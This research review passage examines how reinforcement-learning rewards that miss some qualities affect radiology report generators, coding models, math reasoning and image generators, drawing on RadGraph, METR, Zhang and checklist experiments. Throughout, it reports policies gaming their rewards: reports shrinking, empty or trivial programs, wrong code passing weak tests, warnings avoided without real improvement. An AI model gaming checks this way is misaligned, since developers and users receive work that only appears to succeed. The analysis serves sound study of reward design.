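Treating blanks as unknown therefore can't teach a policy to report calcium in the aorta if the label set has no entry for it. The condition can also fail for only some cases of a finding. If intensive-care reports never mention an enlarged heart, cases recorded in the clinic can substitute for the unrecorded ones only if they look the same on film. Otherwise someone has to read some intensive-care films directly. Reading a random sample would supply both the missing positives and an estimate of α.

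## Do unchecked qualities get worse, or only fail to improve?

All four remedies take effort, and they can't fix every omission. A developer whose labels don't cover calcium in the aorta still has to decide whether to train on them. Training does no harm on calcium, and may improve much else, if the policy keeps mentioning it as often as before, but a drop in mentions means that training has removed something the model could already do.

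A study can answer this question by measuring a quality that the reward doesn't cover in the same policy before and after training. Audits of finished outputs and comparisons of two rewards are easy to mistake for this kind of study, but they don't measure the model before training. If an audit finds that half of the outputs are badly documented, the share may have been just as high before training. If rewarding speed produces faster programs than rewarding correctness alone, the policy rewarded for correctness may still write faster programs than the model it started from.

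Before-and-after measurements are rare. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving qualities of AI-written code other than correctness. Of the 124 studies that trained the model, only 15 measured a quality that the training didn't target.

### Four rewards for one radiology model

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*. They started with RadVLM, a chest X-ray model already trained to imitate radiologists' reports, and trained it with GRPO on four rewards. RadGraph-F1 measures how much two reports overlap in the words that RadGraph marks and the links between those words. BERTScore compares the meaning of all the words in the reports, and GLEU counts the word sequences they share. RadCliQ is a composite that includes RadGraph-F1, BERTScore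 and a comparison based on CheXbert.

They then scored every version on seven metrics. Higher is better for all of them except RadCliQ:

| Training reward | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert F1, pooled | CheXbert F1, mean over labels | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | GREEN | RadCliQ | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 53.3 | 26.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
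| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 59.2 | 29.9 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 61.6 | 29.0 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 29.8 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 48.8 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

Training on RadGraph-F1 raised that score by 1.1 points but made the other six scores worse, and reports shrank to less than half their length. This happened despite a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

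Oddly, training on the other three rewards raised RadGraph-F1 more than training on RadGraph-F1 itself did. This may be partly because the reward used a "complete" version of the metric, while the table reports a "partial" version. The complete version may have risen by more than 1.1 points.

The reports may have become so short because of how F1 is calculated. Adding another marked word raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching the reference is more than half the current score. Suppose a report and its reference each have ten marked words, and four match, so the F1 is 0.40. An eleventh word with a 30% chance of matching raises the expected score to 0.41, while one with a 10% chance lowers it to 0.39. Routine phrases such as "no pneumothorax" easily exceed this threshold, but rare findings often don't. That would fit the CheXbert results, where the score fell by 30% when all labels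 were pooled and by 40% when rare labels counted as much as common ones.

Training on either BERTScore or GLEU alone improved every metric in the table, so the table doesn't show that a reward needs several ingredients. Both metrics compare the whole text, so a policy that drops "mildly" or the calcium in the aorta generally loses some reward if the radiologist mentioned it. But it loses none for dropping an enlarged heart that the radiologist also left out. The experiment couldn't have detected that omission either, because all seven metrics compare the policy's report with the radiologist's.

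Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, considered two clinical rewards for the same task and rejected both. One was F1 on the CheXpert labels. Scores varied widely among four reports on the same film, and training on them repeatedly collapsed early. A single label can cause such variation, because if the reference has only one positive label, a report that misses it scores 0, however good the rest of the report is.

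They objected that RadGraph-F1 can score nonsense above readable text. For a normal film, a readable report scored 0.50, while a string of repeated keywords that began "lungs lungs clear clear" scored 0.75. They chose BLEU-4 instead, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words. With BLEU-4, the readable report scored 0.167 and the keywords scored 0.029.

Yet in their before-and-after comparison, training on RadGraph-F1 did no visible damage:

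| Training reward | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.118 | 0.277 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.123 | 0.281 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 0.293 | 0.506 |

Here the qualities outside the reward improved very slightly, whereas in Gundersen and colleagues' experiment they fell sharply. The difference may be due to how tightly each team restrained the policy. Guo and colleagues make the drift penalty stronger for poor reports. They also periodically reset the policy to its best checkpoint so far, judged by several language metrics as well as RadGraph-F1. If they also did this in the RadGraph-F1 run, it would have discarded any version whose reports were turning into fragments, because the checkpoint score covers some of what the reward leaves out.

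A run without the drift penalty gave a similar result. With BLEU-4 as the reward, BLEU-4 rose from 0.118 to 0.132, but CheXpert F1 fell from 0.474 to 0.463. The reward in that run soon collapsed, so these figures presumably come from a checkpoint saved before then.

BLEU-4 contains no medical knowledge, but it often agreed with the clinical labels. Before training, the two metrics gave a sampled report an advantage of the same sign 76% of the time. BLEU-4 can also reflect details that the labels can't, such as severity. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the reference report describes the heart as mildly enlarged. The model described it as moderately enlarged before reinforcement learning and mildly enlarged afterwards. This is one selected example, but it shows how a crude text comparison can protect a feature that a specialist labeller doesn't record.

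### Code that passes its tests

Most of the evidence on software shows what tests miss, not the effects of training on them. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model, and couldn't see the tests. It passed them in 38% of runs. METR then read 15 of the submissions and found that all of them needed further work before the projects could have merged them.

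| Fault | Share of the 11 submissions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that the passing submissions would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work. The original tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours.

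The table also shows that poor documentation and formatting were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed. If passing is unrelated to the quality of documentation, training that rewards passing would make documentation neither better nor worse, unless the two compete for the agent's time. But four submissions are far too few to establish that they are unrelated.

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had merged, without being told which patches came from AI, and accepted only 68% of the human ones. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

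The study also compares models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The merge rate rose over that period, but by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the pass rate. The gap between the two rates can grow even if quality doesn't change, because METR counts every patch that fails the tests as rejected. If maintainers always accept half of the passing patches, for example, a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 60% raises the merge rate from 20% to 30%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 30. METR calls the trend weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

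Comparing successive models can't isolate the effect of test-based rewards, because developers change much else between releases, but it does provide evidence against a general decline in unchecked qualities. METR describes the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as mostly an improvement in code quality. Across thirteen current models, Kadam found that the more capable ones write more maintainable and more secure code, though not faster code. However, in one benchmark, even the best agents left security holes in working code on about four in ten tasks.

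Studies that compare rewards most often look at speed. In *RLPF* (2026), 36.6% of the correct programs from a policy trained only on correctness were no faster than a baseline, compared with 15.0% when the reward also covered performance. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that, after 10,000 training steps, ordinary test-based training did worse than speed-aware rewards at every required level of speed. Some speed-aware rewards also improved correctness as much as runs designed for correctness did. Both results support rewarding speed when it matters to the developer, but neither shows that training on tests made programs slower than they were before training.

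The cleanest before-and-after experiment concerns programs that pass a few simple tests but fail on less obvious inputs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same small coding model on 250 short Python tasks with two rewards. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task. The training runs were otherwise identical, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhang then scored both trained models on tasks outside the training set, using test suites of the larger kind.

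The policies trained with the smaller and larger test suites both gained between 2.3 and 2.9 percentage points over the starting model on new tasks from the same collection. Across all the new tasks, the policy trained with the larger suite scored only 0.20 points higher than the other, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. The weakly tested policy therefore got better on inputs that its reward rarely or never checked. A program that solves the task properly tends to pass both suites, so the unchecked quality improved along with the checked one.

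The weak tests did inflate the reward. By the end, the policy trained on them was earning 8.37 points more reward than the other, with no matching gain in ability. About 15% of the programs it earned reward for failed the larger suite. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these cases and confirmed that the program was wrong in 48% of them. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the larger suite, unusual conventions or time limits.

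The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during 400 training steps, or during 800 steps with two other small models. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. When a group contained both a correct program and a wrong one that passed, GRPO gave them equal credit, so it didn't favour the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every program that passed was wrong. The update did favour errors in those groups, but evidently not enough to outweigh the updates from the other groups.

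Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. The average may also hide some harm. On new tasks where the original tests were known to accept wrong programs, the weakly tested policy scored 1.6 points lower than the other. But with a second model, it scored 1.4 points higher, so the gap may be due to chance.

Handling unusual inputs is also close to what tests measure. Readability is less closely related to it, and Kadam's own training experiments bear on it. In one, Kadam used GRPO to train two versions of Google's Gemma 4, rewarding programs that passed their tests and triggered no warnings from a code analyser. Kadam then compared the trained models with untrained ones, choosing the best of four programs in both cases. Training brought a clear advantage only in the number of warnings, not in complexity, ratings by two language-model judges or security tests.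 The models had learned to avoid the analyser's warnings without clearly improving in the qualities those warnings are supposed to indicate.

The review also found that policies rewarded for quality but not correctness ended up writing empty, trivial or very short programs. An empty file has no warnings, just as a very short X-ray report has few words that can fail to match. In both cases the policy can raise its reward by leaving material out. A test suite is harder to satisfy this way, because an empty program fails it. Quality fell under rubric training because policies took the opposite shortcut and met more criteria by writing more.

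### Right answers from flawed steps

In mathematics, developers usually check only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. Some try to cover the reasoning with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Having experts label enough steps is too expensive, so a common method estimates the labels from final answers. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model complete it several times, and counts how many completions reach the known answer. One version labels the step correct if any completion does.

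This passes flawed steps because models can recover from mistakes. Suppose a step states that the first ten odd numbers add up to 90, when the sum is really 100. Most completions carry the error forward, but a few recalculate. If each completion has a 20% chance of recovering, the chance that at least one of eight does so is

1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%

Suppose completions from a sound step succeed 60% of the time, so a sound step almost always passes. The difference between the pass rates of sound and flawed steps, which is J in Rad and colleagues' model, is then only about 0.17. Sampling more completions makes the label worse. With 32 completions, the flawed step passes 99.9% of the time and J falls below 0.001.

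A developer can instead use the share of successful completions as the label. The flawed step then gets 0.2 and the sound one 0.6. But this share also depends on how hard the rest of the problem is, so a flawed step in an easy problem can score higher than a sound step in a hard one.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, found that reward models trained on such labels were worse at locating errors than those trained on step-by-step judgments from people or a language model. To address this, the team kept only the examples on which the estimated labels and a language-model judge agreed. The finding is evidence that the labels miss flawed reasoning, but it doesn't show whether training a policy on them makes its reasoning worse.

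In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded reasoning directly. It trained a verifier on proofs that experts had graded, and another model to check whether the faults the verifier reported were real. It then used the verifier's grades as the reward for a model that writes proofs, which reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. So reasoning can improve greatly once the reward covers it, but the result doesn't show whether earlier training on final answers had made reasoning worse or only failed to improve it.

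In controlled arithmetic experiments, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) made a checker systematically accept certain wrong answers. Depending on the pattern of errors, training either stalled at a mediocre level or collapsed, and the overall error rate didn't predict which. Zhang contrasts this work with the findings from Zhang's own weak tests, which also accepted the same wrong programs every time but did little harm. This was possibly because the accepted errors were scattered over many tasks and took many forms, so the policy found no single trick that worked everywhere. A checker with the same error rate but one simple loophole could do much more harm.

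### Pictures scored by an object detector

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, with a reward based on an object detector, which isn't designed to judge whether a picture looks good. The training raised the model's score on GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether images contain the right objects in the right number and position, from 63% to 95%.

Without the drift penalty, the generator scored well below the starting model on separate measures of image quality. Adding the penalty kept quality close to the starting level, and the generator still reached about the same GenEval score, though it needed more training. The penalty also preserved variety in another experiment, where the reward came from a model of human preferences. Without it, the pictures for a given prompt came to look much alike.

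This is before-and-after evidence, both with and without the drift penalty, which the radiology studies lack for RadGraph-F1. It fits the earlier theory that a drift penalty preserves what the reward ignores unless the reward works against it. It also suggests that the detector reward did work against image quality to some extent, perhaps because plain, clearly separated objects are easier to detect.

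Hong and colleagues' results with a detector reward were more favourable. Realism also rose, although the detector doesn't measure it.

### Why a developer may not notice a decline

An average can hold steady while one feature disappears, as happened when Yue and Vance's models stopped naming former capitals. A developer has to measure the feature itself to catch such a loss, and detecting a small loss takes many cases. For example, if a policy mentions 40% of mildly enlarged hearts before training and 35% afterwards, and the two measurements use separate sets of films, the developer needs about 1,470 confirmed cases in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

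Using the same films both times requires far fewer confirmed cases. Suppose the trained policy drops the finding on 7% of the films and adds it on 2%, for the same net loss of five points. About 280 confirmed cases are enough, because films with no change no longer add noise. If the feature appears on 2% of films, finding 280 cases still requires screening about 14,000 films, but the developer can reuse the set for every later training run as long as none of its films enter the training data.

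A check before training can help developers decide where to look. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count predicted which tasks would later give undeserved reward (rank correlation 0.80). On the flagged tasks, 46% of rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on tasks with no sign of a problem. A radiology developer could similarly sample reports from the starting model and compare their rewards with radiologists' readings of the films. That would show which findings have no effect on the reward and which lower it, and so which most need confirmed cases.

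## Does requiring a complete answer make it more accurate?

A developer who knows which findings a policy neglects can require it to address all of them, but its answers may still be wrong. For example, a radiology model could fill in a form with a box for every finding and lose reward for each box it leaves blank. It could no longer skip the enlarged heart without losing reward, but it could still complete the form by wrongly writing "absent" in that box.

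### A checklist that a second model reads

Vosoughi and colleagues tested this idea as part of a larger experiment. They split the reading of a chest X-ray between two models. The first, the policy, receives the X-ray and fills in a checklist of 12 findings, recording whether each is present, which side it is on and a short note. It can leave findings out. The second, the checker, receives the checklist and one sentence from a radiologist's report, but not the X-ray, and checks whether the checklist supports the sentence. The policy never receives the sentence, so it can't tailor its answers to it.

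CheXpert's rules extracted the labels from the reports. The films come in matched pairs whose labels agree on 11 findings and differ on the twelfth. If a pair differs on pleural effusion, for example, "No pleural effusion" agrees with one film's label and contradicts the other's. A checklist earns a reward of 1 if the checker's verdict agrees with the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO compares 16 checklists for each film.

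The main measure of success is the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the checker accepts the sentence for 70 of the films it fits and 40 of the films it doesn't. Sensitivity is 70%, specificity is 60%, and the index is 30%. The index is the same as J in Rad and colleagues' model of an unreliable checker. A checklist that is the same for every film leads to one right verdict in each pair, so it earns half the possible reward but has an index of zero.

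### What happened to the blanks

During training, a program put each checklist's findings in a fixed order and marked any unmentioned ones as absent before the checker read it. The reward never penalised omissions, so leaving out pneumothorax had almost the same effect as marking it absent. The policy listed 10.4 findings on average before training. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced policies that listed an average of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9.

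A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shortened its checklists even more in a single run with the same reward. It listed 2.2 findings per film before training and exactly one afterwards, which it marked present, with no detected gain in the index. Its checklists shrank because the reward did not penalize omitted findings, as with the very short reports that followed training on RadGraph-F1.

The main model did learn something about the films. Vosoughi and colleagues used three checkers to score its saved checklists for patients outside the training data: the one used in training, the medical model MedGemma, and a simple rule that compares the checklist's mark with the sentence. The index started at 2% to 4% and rose by 12.6 points under the rule and 11.8 under MedGemma, but only 6.6 under the training checker. Because these totals are still low, even the trained checklists were weak evidence.

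The learning was also uneven across findings. A group of 16 checklists provides a signal only if some verdicts are right and others wrong. That happened in 42% to 48% of the groups for effusion and edema (fluid in the lungs), but in only 2% to 4% of those for pneumothorax, lung lesions and fractures. Sentences about pneumothorax were the most common in training, yet in one run only 13 of their 334 groups provided a signal.

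How many checklists differ matters more here than how often a finding comes up. If a policy marks pneumothorax present in 0.2% of its checklists, a group of 16 has about a 3% chance of containing both "present" and "absent". At 5%, the chance is 56%. Requiring an entry for pneumothorax doesn't change this, because the policy can write "absent" 16 times. Other radiology rewards have the same problem. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), 35.5% of groups had no variation in reward when training films were selected at random. Choosing films for diversity reduced this to 16.9%.

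An entry can be filled in every time and still be uninformative. In two of the three runs, the policy marked cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) present on every validation film, so its entry did not help distinguish patients who had the condition from those who did not.

### Charging for every blank

Vosoughi and colleagues then repeated the three runs with a charge for omissions:

reward = verdict − 0.25 × (unmentioned findings / 12), but never below zero

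A checklist that leads to the right verdict earns 0.917 if it lists eight findings and 1 if it lists all 12. A wrong verdict earns 0 either way. The policy can avoid the penalty by writing "absent" for the four missing findings, which the program would have done anyway. If all 16 checklists lead to the right verdict, their rewards differ only by length, and GRPO's rescaling turns even small differences into full-sized advantages.

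The penalty for leaving out findings produced complete answers, with all three policies listing all 12 findings on every validation film. The table gives average results on held-out patients as percentage-point differences from the untrained policy. A false alarm means rejecting a sentence that agrees with the film's label.

| Checker | Youden index, no charge | Youden index, with charge | False alarms, no charge | False alarms, with charge |
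|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | +12.6 | +11.2 | −2.7 | +0.6 |
| MedGemma | +11.8 | +10.5 | +3.4 | +5.5 |
| Training checker | +6.6 | +6.9 | +6.8 | +0.6 |

The penalty produced no detectable gain in the index under any checker. The confidence intervals allow for an improvement of at most two to three points, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. False alarms fell under the training checker, but perhaps only because it found an explicit "absent" where there had been a blank.

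The extra entries also differed from run to run. Two of the policies marked fewer findings present than their counterparts without the penalty, and the third marked more. Both changes are compatible with giving a complete answer. On 149 validation films where the report sentence correctly denied a finding, the third policy marked that finding present 69 times, while its counterpart did so 42 times.

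An earlier version of the experiment had a similar outcome by accident. It gave no reward to checklists with formatting errors, and the policy learned to list all 12 findings. The number it marked present stayed between 4.6 and 4.9, and the index didn't detectably change. This is weaker evidence because the learning rate was ten times lower and removing the formatting penalty at that rate didn't help either.

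Studies of human radiologists have also had mixed results. *Structured reporting in radiology*, a systematic review, includes one study in which prefilled templates alone didn't change the error rate, and another in which carefully constructed ones helped reduce errors.

### Complete labels can also teach an empty answer

A policy might do better if it is trained on the correct answer for every box in a checklist rather than on a verdict about one sentence. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore trained the same model to copy complete checklists derived from the labels. The trained model marked nothing as present on about nine in ten films, and the index didn't improve.

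This happens because the labels are mostly negative. They average 1.63 positive findings per film, so a checklist that marks all 12 absent gets 86% of its entries right. A model trained to predict the most likely mark will write "present" only when it gives the finding a probability above 50%, which is rare on a difficult film.

The fix gave each positive mark 6.35 times the weight of a negative one, the ratio of negatives to positives. The model should then mark a finding present once its probability exceeds 1/7.35, or about 14%. The weighting raised the index by 15.1 points under the simple rule, compared with 9.7 for a reinforcement learning run on the same validation pairs. False alarms rose by 7.6 points. Both supervised versions had to fill in every box, but only the weighted one learned to tell films apart. Each figure comes from a single run, though the difference between the two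 versions is large.

All these figures measure agreement with labels from a single dataset's reports, not with a radiologist's reading of the films. Such reports can omit over 40% of enlarged hearts, according to *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, so some checklists that correctly mark the heart may count as wrong. The main experiment also failed one of its own tests. Vosoughi and colleagues had required confidence that false alarms rose by no more than five points under both the simple rule and MedGemma. On held-out patients, the upper confidence limit on the rise under MedGemma was 8.8 points, so they describe the result as a trade-off.

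### How an evaluator reads a blank

The effect of a blank also depends on the checker. Vosoughi and colleagues gave eight checkers the same saved checklists and looked at sentences such as "No pleural effusion" when the checklist didn't mention the finding. The table shows how often each checker accepted the sentence, first with blanks left in place and then with every unmentioned finding marked "absent".

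| Checker | Correct denial, blank | Correct denial, "absent" | Incorrect denial, blank | Incorrect denial, "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1% | 80% | 1% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40% | 99% | 44% | 96% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45% | 97% | 49% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 99% | 54% | 96% |
| Training checker | 64% | 99% | 66% | 97% |
| MedGemma-4B | 79% | 99% | 72% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91% | 100% | 80% | 97% |
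| Phi-4-mini | 97% | 99% | 84% | 97% |

Gemma-3-4B treated a blank as no support for a denial, while Phi-4-mini treated it almost the same as "absent". Neither could use a blank to tell true denials from false ones, because a blank contains no information about the film. Entering "absent" instead made the checkers accept more denials, both true and false.

Measured progress can therefore change while the policy stays the same. With the training checker, the estimated gain in the index on the validation pairs was 3.8 points for the checklists as written and 6.0 with the blanks filled in and the findings in the fixed order. With MedGemma, the estimate fell from 7.0 to 3.1. Neither change is statistically clear alone, but the difference between the two changes is clear, at 6.2 points with an interval from 2.0 to 10.5. In a later analysis of the held-out patients, the difference was 7.7 points.

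Blanks also help explain why the training checker raised so many false alarms on the checklists as written. The increase was 21.1 points for the policy that listed 7.6 findings, 10.5 for the one that listed 10.7, and 4.2 for the one that listed 11.9. Three policies are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this order if the checker was rejecting true denials because an entry was missing.

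Telling the checkers what a blank means only partly solved the problem. Vosoughi and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions stating that any unlisted finding was absent. The training checker's false alarms then depended much less on whether the absences were written out, but MedGemma's behaviour didn't detectably change. Marking the blanks "not assessed" didn't reduce the training checker's false alarms, and it increased them for denials. They also asked MedGemma to quote the relevant checklist entry. In 42% of cases where there was no such entry, it quoted the sentence it was supposed to check.

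The difference between checkers may not matter in easier tasks. In a study of everyday photographs, two untrained models listed the objects they saw, and two checkers read the lists with and without the blanks filled in. The researchers detected no comparable effect, but the models named the target object correctly in about 95% of photographs, so there was little room for one.

Some evaluation systems spell out these conventions in more detail. *RadMatch* (2026), which compares radiology reports finding by finding, doesn't count "No consolidation" as denying a mass, but it does count calling an organ "normal" as denying abnormalities in that organ. The labelling instructions in *MOSAIC* (2025) separate "not mentioned" from "denied" for datasets that record denials, and combine the two for other datasets. A developer can't recover the distinction from labels that combine them.

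### Separate rewards for coverage and truth

Vosoughi and colleagues suggest giving separate credit for correctly stating that a feature is present and for correctly stating that one is absent. They compare this to work on image captions in *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses one reward for completeness and another for correctness. To measure completeness, several models write questions about an image, and a judge tries to answer them from the caption alone. To measure correctness, the method splits the caption into short claims, and a judge checks each one against the image.

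Tang and colleagues trained a small model with each reward alone and with both. They then measured how many questions a judge could answer from its captions (coverage) and how well the captions' claims matched the image (correctness):

| Reward | Charts, coverage | Charts, correctness | Images of text, coverage | Images of text, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
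| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding only correctness cut coverage of images of text by almost ten points, presumably because a caption that says less has fewer claims to get wrong. Rewarding only completeness raised coverage of charts but slightly lowered both scores on images of text. Training with both rewards raised all four scores. This is the best evidence that rewarding completeness can help, but the completeness reward was paired with a second reward based on the image. A radiology version would need a judge that can read X-rays reliably, and the completeness reward would still not account for any finding that no question covers.

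*DobicVLM* shows the risk of rewarding coverage with a cruder test, since part of its reward is credit for merely naming anatomical terms. Physicians who compared its reports with radiologists' reports accepted 60.2% as complete, against 62.7% for the model it started from. They judged 65.1% free enough of invented findings, against 68.8%. Acceptance of its follow-up advice fell from 48.3% to 30.9%, which the paper attributes to a limit on length and a reward that compares only the Impression section. The evaluation covered only 69 cases, and the model also had supervised training on new reports, so the reward may not be responsible for every change.

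### Rewards for each region of the film

Another way to require completeness is to score each part of the film. In Musinguzi and colleagues' method, the policy lists regions of the chest, draws a box around each and describes what it shows before writing the report. The reward is zero for any region the policy leaves out. For a region it includes, the reward depends on the position of the box, and the description adds to it only if the box overlaps the correct one by more than 25%.

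When rewarded for position alone, the policy found the regions but gave different regions identical descriptions, the region-level version of writing "absent" in every box. The full reward did better. In a smaller experiment, RadGraph-F1 was 23.7 with credit for both position and description, 20.7 with position alone and 21.2 with neither. The paper also reports 20.3 for descriptions alone, worse than no reward. But all five scores for that run match those of a run described elsewhere as having both rewards and no minimum overlap, so it is unclear which rewards the descriptions-alone run used.

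Musinguzi and colleagues also compared rewarding the region-by-region reasoning, the final report, or both. RadGraph-F1 was 21.0 when they rewarded only the report, 23.2 for only the reasoning and 27.9 for both. The policy rewarded only for reasoning tended to list a left and a right effusion separately, where radiologists would write "bilateral". Because RadGraph is also part of the reward, these gains may overstate the improvement in accuracy.

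Huang and colleagues also reward the reasoning and the report separately in ARIVE. They removed each reward in turn and tested each resulting policy on 142 films with hand-checked regions. Without the reward for findings in the reasoning, the final report's CheXbert F1, averaged over labels, fell from 0.444 to 0.389. Without the CheXbert reward for the report, F1 fell to 0.392, even though the policy located regions more accurately. The declines were much smaller on the full test set, from 0.408 to 0.400 without the reasoning reward and to 0.388 without the report reward.

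ARIVE's reports left out few of the findings in its reasoning. In 100 other cases, a language model identified 449 positive or uncertain findings in the reasoning, and 23 of them were missing from the reports. A reward for carrying findings into the report can recover such omissions, but not findings that the reasoning missed.

### More weight for rare findings

ARIVE gives rare findings extra weight, making each finding's weight inversely proportional to the square root of its share of all positive labels in the training data. If effusions are 16 times as common as fractures, a fracture counts four times as much. Suppose the reference mentions both and the policy's report mentions only the effusion. With equal weights, the report's F1 is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. With the extra weight, it is 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33, so missing the fracture lowers the score by twice as much.

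On the 142 films, removing the weights lowered the F1 averaged over labels from 0.444 to 0.400, while the F1 with all labels pooled stayed at 0.505. This suggests that the weights helped with rare findings without hurting overall accuracy, though a few cases of a rare finding can greatly change an average over labels. On the full test set, removing the weights lowered the averaged F1 only from 0.408 to 0.400 and the pooled F1 from 0.545 to 0.538.

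ARIVE's weighting also differs from the one that helped Vosoughi and colleagues' supervised model. That one applied only to positive marks, which made the model more likely to report a finding. ARIVE's weight applies to every error on a rare finding, including a false positive. If a radiologist leaves out a real fracture and the policy reports it alongside an effusion, the F1 falls from 1 to 0.33, whereas without the weight it would fall to 0.67. The weight that discourages missing recorded fractures therefore also doubles the penalty, in this case, for reporting an unrecorded one. No weight can help if all five reports in a group leave the fracture out.

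A comparison in the same paper suggests that scoring against a reference report can undervalue completeness. A radiologist graded 100 reports each from ARIVE and Qwen3.5, a much larger general-purpose model, while looking at the films. Qwen3.5's reports contained 216 observations that weren't in the references, and ARIVE's contained 66. Yet their average grades were almost equal, at 3.51 and 3.47 out of 5. Huang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist may have accepted some of the extra observations after seeing the film. The references averaged only 3.88. A reward based on them would count all 216 observations as errors, including any that were correct.
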